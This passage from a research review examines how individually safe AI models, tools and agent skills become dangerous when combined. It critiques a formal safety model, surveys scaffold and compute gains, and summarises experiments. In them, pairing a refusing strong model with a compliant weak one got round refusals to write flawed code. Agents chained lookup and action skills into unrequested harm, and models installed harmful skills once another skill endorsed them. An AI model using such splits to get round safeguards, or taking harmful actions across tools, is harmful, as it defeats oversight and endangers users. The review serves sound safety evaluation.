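A safety check based on the shorter list would approve the system in the worked example, even though that system reaches bulk export in two rounds. The shorter list includes the direct inputs of rule 6 but leaves out other ways of obtaining them. Lists of dangerous AI combinations could easily have the same gap. For example, a list might include a password-guessing program paired with a login page but omit a coding model paired with the same page, which might be just as dangerous because the model could write the program.

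### Errors in the later theorems

Spera also claims that capabilities have diminishing returns, a property called submodularity, which means that adding a capability to a larger system never expands its reach by more than adding it to a smaller one. The three-capability example contradicts this. Adding *u*₂ to an empty system makes one more capability reachable, but adding it to a system that already has *u*₁ makes two more reachable, *u*₂ and *f*.

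This error also invalidates Spera's guarantee for greedy search, which adds whatever brings the largest immediate gain. If returns diminished, greedy search would achieve at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. But suppose *u*₁ and *u*₂ together give 100 further capabilities, while *w*₁ and *w*₂ each give one further capability alone. With room for two additions, greedy search chooses *w*₁ and *w*₂ and ends up with four capabilities, while choosing *u*₁ and *u*₂ would give 102. The guarantee does hold when every rule has a single input, but then parts that are safe alone are also safe together. Greedy search is therefore unreliable in the systems where dangerous combinations can surprise testers.

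The second error concerns how hard it is to check a suspected minimal unsafe set. The check can be done in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Spera claims that the problem is coNP-complete, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any coNP-complete problem. The check computes one closure for the whole set, which must include something forbidden, and one for each version with a single member removed, which must not. Smaller subsets need no separate check, because every subset of a safe set is safe. A set of 20 capabilities therefore takes 21 quick computations.

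Spera's proof relies on a problem about minimal transversals. Given a list of groups, a transversal is a set that contains at least one member of every group, and it is minimal if removing any member would leave some group without one. Spera treats checking whether a set is a minimal transversal as coNP-complete, but one can easily check this by testing the set against every group, then testing it again with each member removed in turn. *Capability Safety as Datalog* repeats the mistake.

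Finding the smallest unsafe set is hard. Suppose a dangerous process has many steps and each component can perform some of them. Choosing the fewest components that cover every step is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can also be impractical. If a process has 30 steps and two interchangeable components can perform each one, 60 components produce 2³⁰ minimal unsafe sets, more than a billion. Spera proposes to compute the full list once and consult it whenever agents join a system. Computing the new system's closure directly would usually be simpler, since it is fast and needs no list.

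The third error is the most important for forecasting. Spera defines a "near-miss frontier", a list of capabilities that a system could add safely and that are the only missing input of some rule. Spera wrongly claims that any safe addition a system doesn't already have must be on this list. Suppose that *x* and *y* together give *z*, and that a system has neither. The rule is missing two inputs, so it puts neither on the list, yet the system could safely add *x* and then *y*, and so reach *z*. Spera's wider audit includes the additions with the largest immediate gains, but *x* and *y* each bring nothing beyond themselves at first, so they rank at the bottom. The claim that the audit covers every capability a system could safely acquire is therefore also false.

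A forecaster who relied on the near-miss frontier would overlook any danger that was two components away, even if developers were about to release both. The fast closure procedure already counts the missing inputs of every rule, so the forecaster could partly fix this by also looking at dangerous rules with two or three missing inputs.

### How many tasks need several capabilities at once

The central theorem would matter little if few real tasks had rules with several inputs. Spera looked for such rules in 900 trajectories, records of the steps in tasks that use several tools. In 383 of them (42.6%, 95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%), at least one step depended on several capabilities jointly. The share was 47.4% in the 500 trajectories from ToolBench, a collection of agents' tool calls, and 36.5% in the 400 from TaskBench, a collection of tasks with diagrams of which tools depend on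 which.

Spera labelled the two halves of the sample differently. The TaskBench labels came from the dependencies in the dataset's own diagrams. For ToolBench, a program inferred the dependencies. It recorded a joint dependency when a trajectory contained all the proposed inputs and no chain of single-input rules could have produced the result. This method can wrongly record a joint dependency between tools that only appear together. For example, an agent might check the weather and an exchange rate before it writes a travel summary, even if the summary doesn't need both.

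Two people also labelled 50 of the ToolBench trajectories by hand. They agreed closely with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That figure doesn't measure how often the program was right. Spera acknowledged that the program may have counted too many or too few dependencies, and planned to test it on two more datasets with independent labels.

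Even if the 42.6% is accurate, it shows that rules with several inputs are common in ordinary tasks, not how often combinations are dangerous. The companion paper blurs this distinction by describing the dependencies as the kind that lets two safe agents reach a forbidden goal. *Capability Safety as Datalog* goes further and treats another figure, 38.2%, as the share of cases in which two safe sets produced something forbidden, although the original study reported it as the rate at which a simple planning program started a joint step before all its inputs were ready.

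### What the model assumes

The closure procedure finds only what the rules allow, so it can wrongly label a system safe if nobody has written a rule for a dangerous combination. Rules can also be too broad. Rule 6 in the phone company example treats access to billing and payment records as enough for bulk export, but a real system might let an agent read one customer's records without letting it export everyone's. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian et al., 2026) applied ten such rules to agent skills. The rules flagged 22.25% of pairs of individually safe skills, but human reviewers confirmed only about 18% of the matches.

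It may be impossible to write a complete set of rules for agents that can write and run programs. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no algorithm can predict for every such agent whether it will run a dangerous program. They consider an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program ever finishes, a dangerous one. To predict whether this agent will run the dangerous program, an algorithm would have to predict whether the harmless one finishes, and no algorithm can do that for all programs. If memory and running time are limited, prediction becomes possible in principle but can still take impractically long. The result covers agents in general, so it does not rule out proving that a particular, restricted agent is safe.

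The formal model also assumes that a rule always works once its inputs are present. Real agents make mistakes and sometimes refuse, and Wang and colleagues found that the AI model running the skills determined whether a dangerous combination led to harmful actions. *Unsafe Only in Combination* gives unsafe combinations weights instead of treating them all alike. The assumption may still be reasonable for an attacker who can try many times. If a dangerous route has three steps that each work half the time, one attempt succeeds 12.5% of the time, but at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds about 93% of the time.

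Finally, the model assumes that adding a part never removes a capability. A filter that blocks outgoing messages does remove one, so a system that is safe with the filter may be unsafe without it. Mantel (2002) showed that some security properties emerge only when components are combined, so a whole can also be safer than its parts. Extra tools may also make an agent worse at a task by giving it more ways to go wrong. Before testers treat a safe result for a large system as evidence about its smaller versions, they need to switch off any safeguards that an attacker could remove and check that the added parts aren't making the system less capable.

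## What tools, scaffolds and extra computing add to one model

In the formal model, a system either has a capability or lacks it. In practice, adding a component more often changes how frequently the system succeeds. The change can be large enough that an AI model usually completes a task it almost always failed before. Simple arithmetic explains how this can happen without any change to the AI model, and why the same component can be useless on another task.

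### Repairing a weak step

Suppose a task has five steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A model gets each of four steps right 90% of the time and the other right 5% of the time. If its errors are independent, its success rate on the whole task is 0.9⁴ × 0.05, or 3.3%. A tool that raises the weak step to 90% would raise the overall rate to 0.9⁵, or 59%. Making one of the strong steps perfect instead would raise it only to 3.6%.

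The tool's value also depends on how reliable the other steps are. If each of them worked half the time, the tool would still multiply the success rate by 18, but only from 0.3% to 5.6%. A better model would therefore make the tool more valuable if it made the other steps reliable, but unnecessary if it could do the weak step by itself.

Sometimes a model is unreliable at a step that ordinary software does perfectly. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds for weaker, cheaper ones. The tasks were 3,900 questions about what people believe or want, such as whether someone has noticed a change. Each strong model was given 5% of the questions with their answers and revised its scaffold until it judged the results good enough. The best scaffold raised the average accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini from 49% to 91% without training. Most of the gain came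 from moving unreliable reasoning into code, handling each type of question separately and enforcing the answer format. Longer reasoning by the weak model contributed less. On one of the four benchmarks, part of the gain came from a shortcut, because the best scaffolds reduced the questions to fixed rules.

In other cases the model mainly lacks information. *Proof of Time* (2026) tests judgements about scientific ideas against a fixed archive of older evidence. On one family of questions, accuracy rose from near zero to about two-thirds when models could use tools.

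### Trying again

A system can also improve by making more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would succeed at least once in 60 such attempts about 95% of the time. To benefit, the user also needs a checker, a way to recognise the successful attempt.

Attempts are often not independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem tends to misunderstand it again. In the extreme case, a model with a 5% average solves one task in twenty every time and never solves the others, so 60 attempts at each task leave its score at 5%. A model with a 5% chance on every task would have the same average, so testers have to repeat the same tasks to distinguish the two.

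An unreliable checker limits the gain too. Suppose the same model makes 1,000 attempts and gets 50 right. A checker that accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones would accept those 50 and about 48 wrong answers. The first answer it accepted would be right only 51% of the time, however many attempts the model made. If the checker accepted only 1% of wrong answers, this would rise to 84%. Reliable checkers are easier to find for software than for laboratory work. In a real network, a failed attack may also alert the owner and end the attempts early.

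*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) let models submit up to 999 answers to each task, and compared telling them whether each answer was correct with telling them only that it had been saved. Repeated submission improved results on all the benchmarks in this comparison. Feedback mattered most for a set of expert-level academic questions and for a software engineering benchmark. The academic result may overstate what a user could achieve, because people who ask a model a hard question don't usually have the answer key.

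### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to compare a tool that adds ten points to a maths score with a prompt that adds five points to a programming score. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to improve a model's score as much as a given enhancement does. If a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with the enhancement, and a model without it would need compute *C*′ to reach the same score, the gain is *C*′/*C*.

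A verifier is a model that picks the best of several solutions. In one example, a better way of training the verifier raised a maths score by about 8 points. A model trained with about 200 times as much compute scored about 20 points higher. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the 8-point gain is equivalent to training with about eight times as much compute (200^(8/20) ≈ 8).

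Davidson and colleagues sorted enhancements into five categories and estimated gains and costs from published results. Some of their estimates were:

| Enhancement | Category | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Tools | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
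| Chain of thought, a prompt to reason step by step | Prompting | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Scaffolding | More than 10 on programming | None | About 80 |
| A verifier that chooses among 100 solutions | Solution choice | More than 26 on maths | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific papers | Data | About 5 on science, more than 67 on maths | About 10% | 1 |

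Most of the enhancements studied had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These numbers describe models from 2020 to 2023 and are now out of date. Developers have since trained models to reason step by step, so telling a current model to do so would bring a much smaller gain.

A gain on one benchmark is a poor guide to gains on others. Toolformer's gain was more than 20 on factual questions, but it showed no significant improvement in translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. LATS had a gain of more than 10 on programming and roughly 400 on a question-answering benchmark, though the second estimate rests on only two data points. Gains vary partly because most enhancements help with a narrow set of tasks, as a calculator does with arithmetic, while more training helps with almost everything. Gains are also measured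 against the effect of extra training, so if training barely improves a score, even a slight improvement from a tool will look enormous. Researchers also tend to publish results on benchmarks where their method does well.

Compute-equivalent gain has no meaning when a model can't do the task at all without the enhancement. For example, no amount of training would have let the language model in the library read loan records it couldn't access. The measure is therefore least useful for combinations that add a new kind of capability.

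Gains from several enhancements probably can't be multiplied together either. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns but had little data. In one of their examples, developers added six enhancements one after another to AlphaCode, a system for programming contests. The share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2% overall, but three of the six slightly lowered it. Those drops were around a percentage point or less, so some may be noise.

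### Inference, systems and asset gains

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader division, with three main kinds of non-model gain. A non-model gain is an improvement in capability that doesn't come from a better base model.

Inference gain comes from using more computing while the model works, rather than during training. Evaluators usually measure this computing in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

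Systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools, prompts and extra training for a narrow purpose. For example, Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. Such a system usually benefits from inference gain too, because with more computing it can examine more code and test more ideas.

Asset gain comes from something that the model's developers and testers don't have, such as classified data, unpublished software flaws or specialised hardware. No public measurement of it exists. Goemans and colleagues argue that it could be large, citing Davidson and colleagues for the claim that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in training compute. That evidence is weak because the estimates of this size concern public mathematics papers and human ratings of how well models follow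 instructions, and Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in them.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Controlled tests now provide much better evidence about scaffolds than was available in 2023. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The simplest scaffold was ReAct, a loop in which the model takes an action, reads the result and decides what to do next. In the second, the model wrote a full plan before carrying it out. The third split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress.

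On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three-role scaffold. These figures exclude runs that a software fault interrupted, and counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. ReAct also had a different web tool and no text editor, so the gap reflects tools as well as scaffolds. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 6 points across the scaffolds. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 22.6% on the easier questions when one scaffold required it to write a full plan first, 23 points below its best result.

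Other comparisons also found large effects. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. After Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, the models it retested scored significantly higher (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*).

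Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models under various scaffolds. In the most extreme cases, switching from a general scaffold to one designed for the benchmark cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy about 100-fold. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance otherwise falls about tenfold a year, so the switch was worth about two years of progress. After they accounted for price and benchmark, scaffolds explained more of the variation in results than models did. However, most of the models were among the best of their time, and a wider range would probably have explained more. Specialist scaffolds may also be too closely fitted to their benchmarks to work as well elsewhere. On GAIA, some models did better with a specialist scaffold and others did worse.

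Scaffolds can change which tasks a model solves without changing its average score. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 was tested with two scaffolds on 39 tasks that involve reproducing scientific results. It solved 32 tasks (82.1%) with each scaffold, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks, so each scaffold solved six that the other failed. A user who could try both and recognise a correct answer would have solved 38. Part of the difference may be luck, since running one scaffold twice would also produce some disagreements.

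Luck is a serious problem in small tests. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that, on a set of 15 customer service tasks, the choice of scaffold changed GPT-4o's score by up to four tasks, or 27 percentage points. Another model solved two more tasks when it repeated one test with nothing changed.

Rankings of models can change with the scaffold too. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similar the rankings were across scaffolds. Agreement was 0.85 on a benchmark for reproducing scientific results but only 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark, where the estimate was very uncertain. A developer who ranks models with one scaffold and does extensive safety testing only on the top model could miss one that is stronger with a different scaffold.

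The most prominent negative result comes from METR, which tests what AI agents can do. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two simple general-purpose scaffolds with commercial ones that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. To allow for chance, METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with the simple ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples, which is no better than chance. GPT-5 did better with Codex than with METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. One reason, METR suggests, is that the commercial scaffolds were mostly designed for use with a person who checks in. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no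 user to respond.

*AgencyBench* (2026) found that Opus 4.5 gained 20.5% when it moved from a general scaffold to Anthropic's own, although the comparison used only ten scenarios. How well a model works with a scaffold may depend on how the model was trained. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a model trained with many kinds of tools and interaction formats performed well across several scaffolds. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that scaffolds can also shift scores on safety tests, by amounts that depend on the benchmark.

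### Teams of agents

Some scaffolds divide a task among several copies of a model. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using the same tools and total computing budget. Teams helped most in financial analysis, where single agents scored 34.9% on average and teams with a coordinator scored 63.1%. The teams did better because several agents could research different parts of a question at once.

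Every kind of team did worse than a single agent on planning tasks in Minecraft. Single agents averaged 56.8%, and teams whose members didn't communicate averaged 17.0%. One agent can make a stone wall, for example, in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team gave one agent the job of finding the recipe and another the job of checking the inventory, which every agent could already see. The agents then used up their tokens on messages to each other. On SWE-bench Verified, teams did 2% to 15% worse than single agents in relative terms.

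Kim and colleagues concluded that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. There are exceptions. On a benchmark of office tasks, single agents averaged 62.9%, while teams that debated among themselves reached 66.4%. The experiment also used a fixed budget, so each member of a team had fewer tokens than an agent working alone. Teams might do better if a user paid for a full budget for every member, but the experiment didn't test that.

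### Larger budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found large gains from inference compute in cybersecurity. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which ordinary users can afford.

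AISI's *More compute, more capability* uses a stricter time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured in hours of human work. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the best models' horizon on narrow cyber tasks rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. AISI still uses the 2.5 million limit for some comparisons, because without it the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

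Extra computing doesn't always help. Every model AISI tested on a benchmark of medical conversations stopped improving within the usual budget, probably because the models had few ways to check their own answers. In METR's software tests, quadrupling the budget of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon.

Even where agents keep improving, one long attempt may eventually become a poor use of tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared agents at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens using Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The agents improved throughout the range, but at the largest budgets they gained less than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. A tenfold increase in independent attempts is always worth 400 points, because a side that makes ten attempts against one has the best result ten times out of eleven, and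 odds of 10 to 1 correspond to 400 Elo points. At the largest budgets, starting again several times and keeping the best result would therefore have been more effective, provided that the user could tell which result was best.

Individual models show a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gained 8.7 points on competition maths when its reasoning budget rose from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, and 7.3 more when it rose to 8,000. The second doubling added only slightly less than the first, although the gain per token fell by more than half.

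### Do better models need less help?

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the base model still limits what any scaffold or budget can achieve, which is the main objection to treating these gains as a separate source of risk. Big Sleep and many other well-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. The number of attempts needed also supports the objection, because it rises as the model's success rate falls. Reaching a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/*p* attempts, where *p* is the success rate per attempt. A model with a 5% success rate needs about 60 attempts, which would cost $600 at AISI's average of $10 per attempt. A model with a 0.01% success rate would need about 30,000 attempts, at a cost of $300,000. If neither the model nor any other component can do an essential step, more attempts won't help.

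Better models may also need less scaffolding. The clearest evidence is from SWE-bench Verified. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of the problems depending on the scaffold, while the range for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 was only 73.2% to 77.6%. A scaffold of about 100 lines of code scored 76.8%, almost as much as a far more elaborate one. The range narrowed partly because scores near the top have less room to vary, but the share of failures eliminated by switching from the worst scaffold to the best also fell, from 30% for the older model to 16% for the newer ones. However, the survey compared more scaffolds for the older model, which tends to widen the range. Epoch AI also observed larger effects on weaker models, and in experiments by Qian and colleagues the weaker of two models gained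 more.

Other measurements show the opposite. Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on scaffolds. Among Anthropic's models, this was true on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffolds shrank from 25 points for the weakest model to 3 for the strongest. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, with the largest for the strongest model. The trend is clearer for inference compute. AISI found that newer models gain more from large token budgets, and that its estimated rate of recent progress in cyber capabilities is about 60% higher at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

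These results are consistent if scaffolds do different jobs. Some compensate for a model's weakness, such as keeping track of files, and become unnecessary once the model overcomes it. Large budgets and access to data help a model more if it rarely makes mistakes, because it can complete the rest of a long task. Starace's results suggest that elaborate scaffolds can still help strong models when the task is difficult enough, although the difference in tools makes this less certain.

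Training can give a model some of the abilities that a scaffold adds. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes attempts to train models to perform as well without a scaffold as a model does with one. Models of the same size fell short, but larger models, longer reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also proves, under an assumption about the difficulty of certain problems, that a scaffold running a search can solve problems that a model limited to short reasoning cannot. Gundlach and colleagues consider whether future models will build whatever tools they need, but expect scaffolds to remain at least as important as they are now.

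Goemans and colleagues reply that even if the best models set the limit on what anyone can do, cheaper components let more people reach levels below that limit, which increases the number who could cause harm. In the work by Qian and colleagues, for example, a strong model wrote the scaffold once and a cheap model could then use it as often as needed. Anyone with a copy of the scaffold could do the same without access to the strong model. But the task in that work was answering questions about people's beliefs, which is very different from breaking into a network, and nobody has shown a gain of that size for a cheap model on a dangerous task.

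To estimate the most that any system could do, forecasters should start with the best available model and test it with a large budget and several scaffolds. To estimate how many people could reach a capability level that the best systems have already passed, they should give more weight to scaffolds and prices, because the largest savings and many of the largest improvements have come from giving cheaper models better support.

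## Experiments that test parts alone and then together

Researchers test whether harmless parts become dangerous together by giving the same tasks to each part alone and then to the combination. They have done this with pairs of models, pairs of agent skills and teams of agents. The combinations often did more harm than their parts, mostly because they bypassed a model's refusals, gave an agent new access or made it more likely to break a rule. None of the experiments clearly produced an ability that the strongest part lacked.

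### A strong model that refuses and a weak one that complies

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) reports the first systematic test of this kind with language models. The test used 100 programming questions, each with three possible security flaws, for a total of 300 examples. A system succeeded if it wrote a working program that contained the chosen flaw. An attacker might try to slip such a program into a shared software project and exploit it later.

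The strong models were three versions of Claude 3, which refused nearly every request of this kind. The weak models were five open models, most of which nearly always answered but often couldn't write a working program. In the combined tests, the strong model did the difficult part, which looked harmless, and the weak model did the easy part that the strong model would have refused.

Dividing a task into steps can help even when one model does all of them. Jones and colleagues therefore tested each model both with a single request for the whole task and by having it do every step itself.

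| Weak model | Alone, single request | Alone, every step | Best result with a Claude 3 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

The best-known result is the 43% success rate of Llama 2 70B combined with Claude 3 Opus. Opus alone never succeeded, and Llama alone never did better than 3.3%. Dividing the task into steps can't explain the jump, because it barely helped either model alone. Combining two Claude models didn't help either, since no such pair did better than 4%.

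The results for Mistral and Mixtral are less striking. In the 2025 conference version of the paper, Jones and colleagues call a model safe with respect to a task if it fails at it alone. Llama 2 70B nearly meets that definition, but Mistral 7B succeeded alone about a quarter of the time. Mixtral gained only 6 points from its best partner, which is less than two standard errors and could be chance. With the smallest Claude model, Mixtral did slightly worse than alone.

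An attacker in 2024 could have used any of these models. The best single model succeeded 25.3% of the time and the best pair 49.7%, so combining models would have roughly doubled that attacker's success rate. The increase from 3% to 43% applies only to someone who had Llama and Claude but not Mistral or Mixtral. To estimate how much risk a combination adds, testers should compare it with the best single component an attacker could get, even if that component isn't part of the combination.

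Claude could probably have written the flawed programs if it hadn't refused, since adding a flaw to a working program is usually easier than writing the program. If so, the pair had no ability that Claude lacked, and Llama helped only because it didn't refuse. Jones and colleagues didn't test a version of Claude without refusal training, which would have settled the question. They acknowledge that better ways of getting round Claude's refusals might have worked at least as well as adding a second model.

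Dividing the work into steps mattered more on another task, which involved writing hacking scripts. The smallest Claude model succeeded 3.8% of the time with a single request, 10.8% when it did every step itself and 13.1% when it worked with Opus. Most of the improvement therefore came from dividing the work, but a tester who hadn't measured the small model doing every step itself would have credited all of it to combining the models.

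Pairs usually did better when they included stronger models. Four of the five weak models did best on the 300 examples when paired with Opus, the strongest Claude model. But Llama 2 13B did worse than the smaller Llama 2 7B with every Claude model, so using a better component doesn't always improve the combination.

GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw, because hiring experts to judge 12,000 outputs would have been too expensive. Even some of the researchers found the programs hard to judge. Errors by GPT-4 are unlikely to explain an increase from 3% to 43%, but they could easily matter for a difference as small as Mixtral's.

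Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found the same pattern in newer models up to GPT-5. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of a set of harmful biology questions correctly when asked directly, and about 45% to 51% when combined with a weak model that could do little better than guess. The set included only questions that strong models could answer when they didn't refuse, so this result also shows a way around refusals rather than a new ability. It had 50 questions, all multiple choice, and choosing the right answer is much easier than carrying out a biological procedure.

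### How many pairs of agent skills could be dangerous

Agent skills are a better test of new access because people install them to let an agent do more. Wang and colleagues applied their ten rules, each describing a dangerous pattern of capabilities, to 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. Their scanner searched each skill's instructions and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over a network and handling passwords. It flagged a skill if these capabilities matched a rule.

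The scanner flagged 869 skills individually. The other 651 form 211,575 pairs, of which the scanner flagged 47,075 (22.25%). In 72% of the flagged pairs, the two skills together could read files and send data out. For example, an expense tracker might read the files and an office tool might send the data out, and neither has to be malicious.

Most of the flags were false alarms, partly because the scanner looked for words as well as working code. For example, a skill with "no API keys needed" in its description could count as one that handles passwords. One person checked 200 matches, 20 for each pattern, and weighted the results by how often each pattern occurred. This gave an estimate that 18.2% of the matches were real risks, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3% to 27.4%.

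That percentage applies to matches, and one pair can match several patterns. If it also holds for pairs, about 4% of all the pairs are risky, or roughly 8,600. The estimate depends heavily on one reviewer, who could see two AI models' verdicts before checking the matches. The models agreed on 159 of the 200 matches, and the reviewer accepted all of those verdicts. A second reviewer who couldn't see the models' verdicts might have reached a different figure.

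Even a 4% rate of risky pairs would matter to someone with many skills. Ten skills form 45 pairs, so a person who chose ten of the 651 at random would have 1.8 risky pairs on average. But people don't choose skills at random, and many would also install one of the 869 skills that the scanner flagged individually. Some of those do give an agent a dangerous set of capabilities without a second skill.

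These figures count opportunities for harm. They don't show how often an agent would take one.

### Explicit requests for harm

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a risky pair makes a model more likely to obey a harmful request. They asked six models to download and run an unknown program, three times for each set of skills.

| Skills installed | Times the models complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
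| One skill from the risky pair | 11 or 12 of 18, depending on the skill |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 |
| The risky pair | 11 of 18 |

The six models complied with this request most often when they had no skills, and the risky pair of skills made no more difference than an unrelated pair. But the models had no working tools and could only reply in text, so the test couldn't have detected any effect of new access.

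In separate tests, Claude models did have working tools, including a command line, so they could already download and run programs without the skills. In nine trials each, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the commands to download and run the program every time, and Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. Opus 4.7 tried to download it in eight trials but never tried to run it.

### When an agent carries information between skills

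An agent can also cause harm that nobody asked for. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) built 150 cases around pairs of skills, one that could only look things up and one that could act. The cases involved areas such as access permissions, network settings and device control. In the main version, the request used ordinary language and didn't tell the agent to combine the skills in a harmful way.

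Xie and colleagues counted a trial as harmful only if the action skill changed something in a simulated environment, and only if the lookup skill had found the thing that it changed. Averaged over nine models, the rates were as follows:

- 0% with only the lookup skill
- 1.4% with only the action skill
- 33.6% with both

The rates for single skills are low partly because a trial counted as harmful only if it included both a discovery and an action, which an agent with one skill could hardly ever produce. The 33.6% is more informative because it measures how often agents with both skills connected them. When the request explicitly told them to use both, the rate rose only to 35.9%, so most of the agents that caused harm didn't need to be told.

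Results varied widely around the average. With both skills, the harm rate was 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4. Even two models from the same company differed greatly, with GPT-5.5 at 48.1% and GPT-5.4 at 4.4%. The harm rate alone doesn't show whether a low rate reflects caution or a failure to complete the task.

In these cases, combining the two skills mainly gives the model more access. The lookup skill finds a target and the action skill can change it, but the model connecting them stays the same, so how often harm follows depends on the model.

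Xie and colleagues tested whether one skill's approval could influence a later decision. Five models had to decide whether to install a harmful skill, either with no advice or after a security-review skill had endorsed it. On average, they installed it in 1.1% of trials without the endorsement and 83.9% with it. Each model had 401 trials in each condition.

| Model | Harm with lookup and action skills | Harmful installation, no endorsement | Harmful installation, endorsed |
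|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 0.0% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.0% | 5.5% | 97.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The agent could install the harmful skill in both conditions, so the endorsement changed only its willingness to do so. Opus 4.5 had the best result in the lookup test but tied for the worst in the endorsement test. A model that resists one kind of combination may therefore be unprotected against another.

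A further test measured how often ten models approved risky requests, such as unsafe decisions about privacy or finance. They approved 15.7% when given unrelated background information and 34.0% when a second skill gave a favourable assessment that stopped short of formal approval. But ordinary information about the task raised the rate to 27.0% without a second skill, so more than half of the increase may not have come from combining skills. Comparing one skill with two would not have revealed this, because adding a skill also adds text for the model to read.

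### Why the skill studies seem to disagree

A risky pair of skills made no difference in Wang and colleagues' control but a very large difference in Xie and colleagues' lookup test. The model faced a different decision in each test. An explicit request to run an unknown program is suspicious whatever skills are installed, and a model can refuse it immediately. In the lookup test, each step could seem ordinary, and the harm came from using one step's result in the next.

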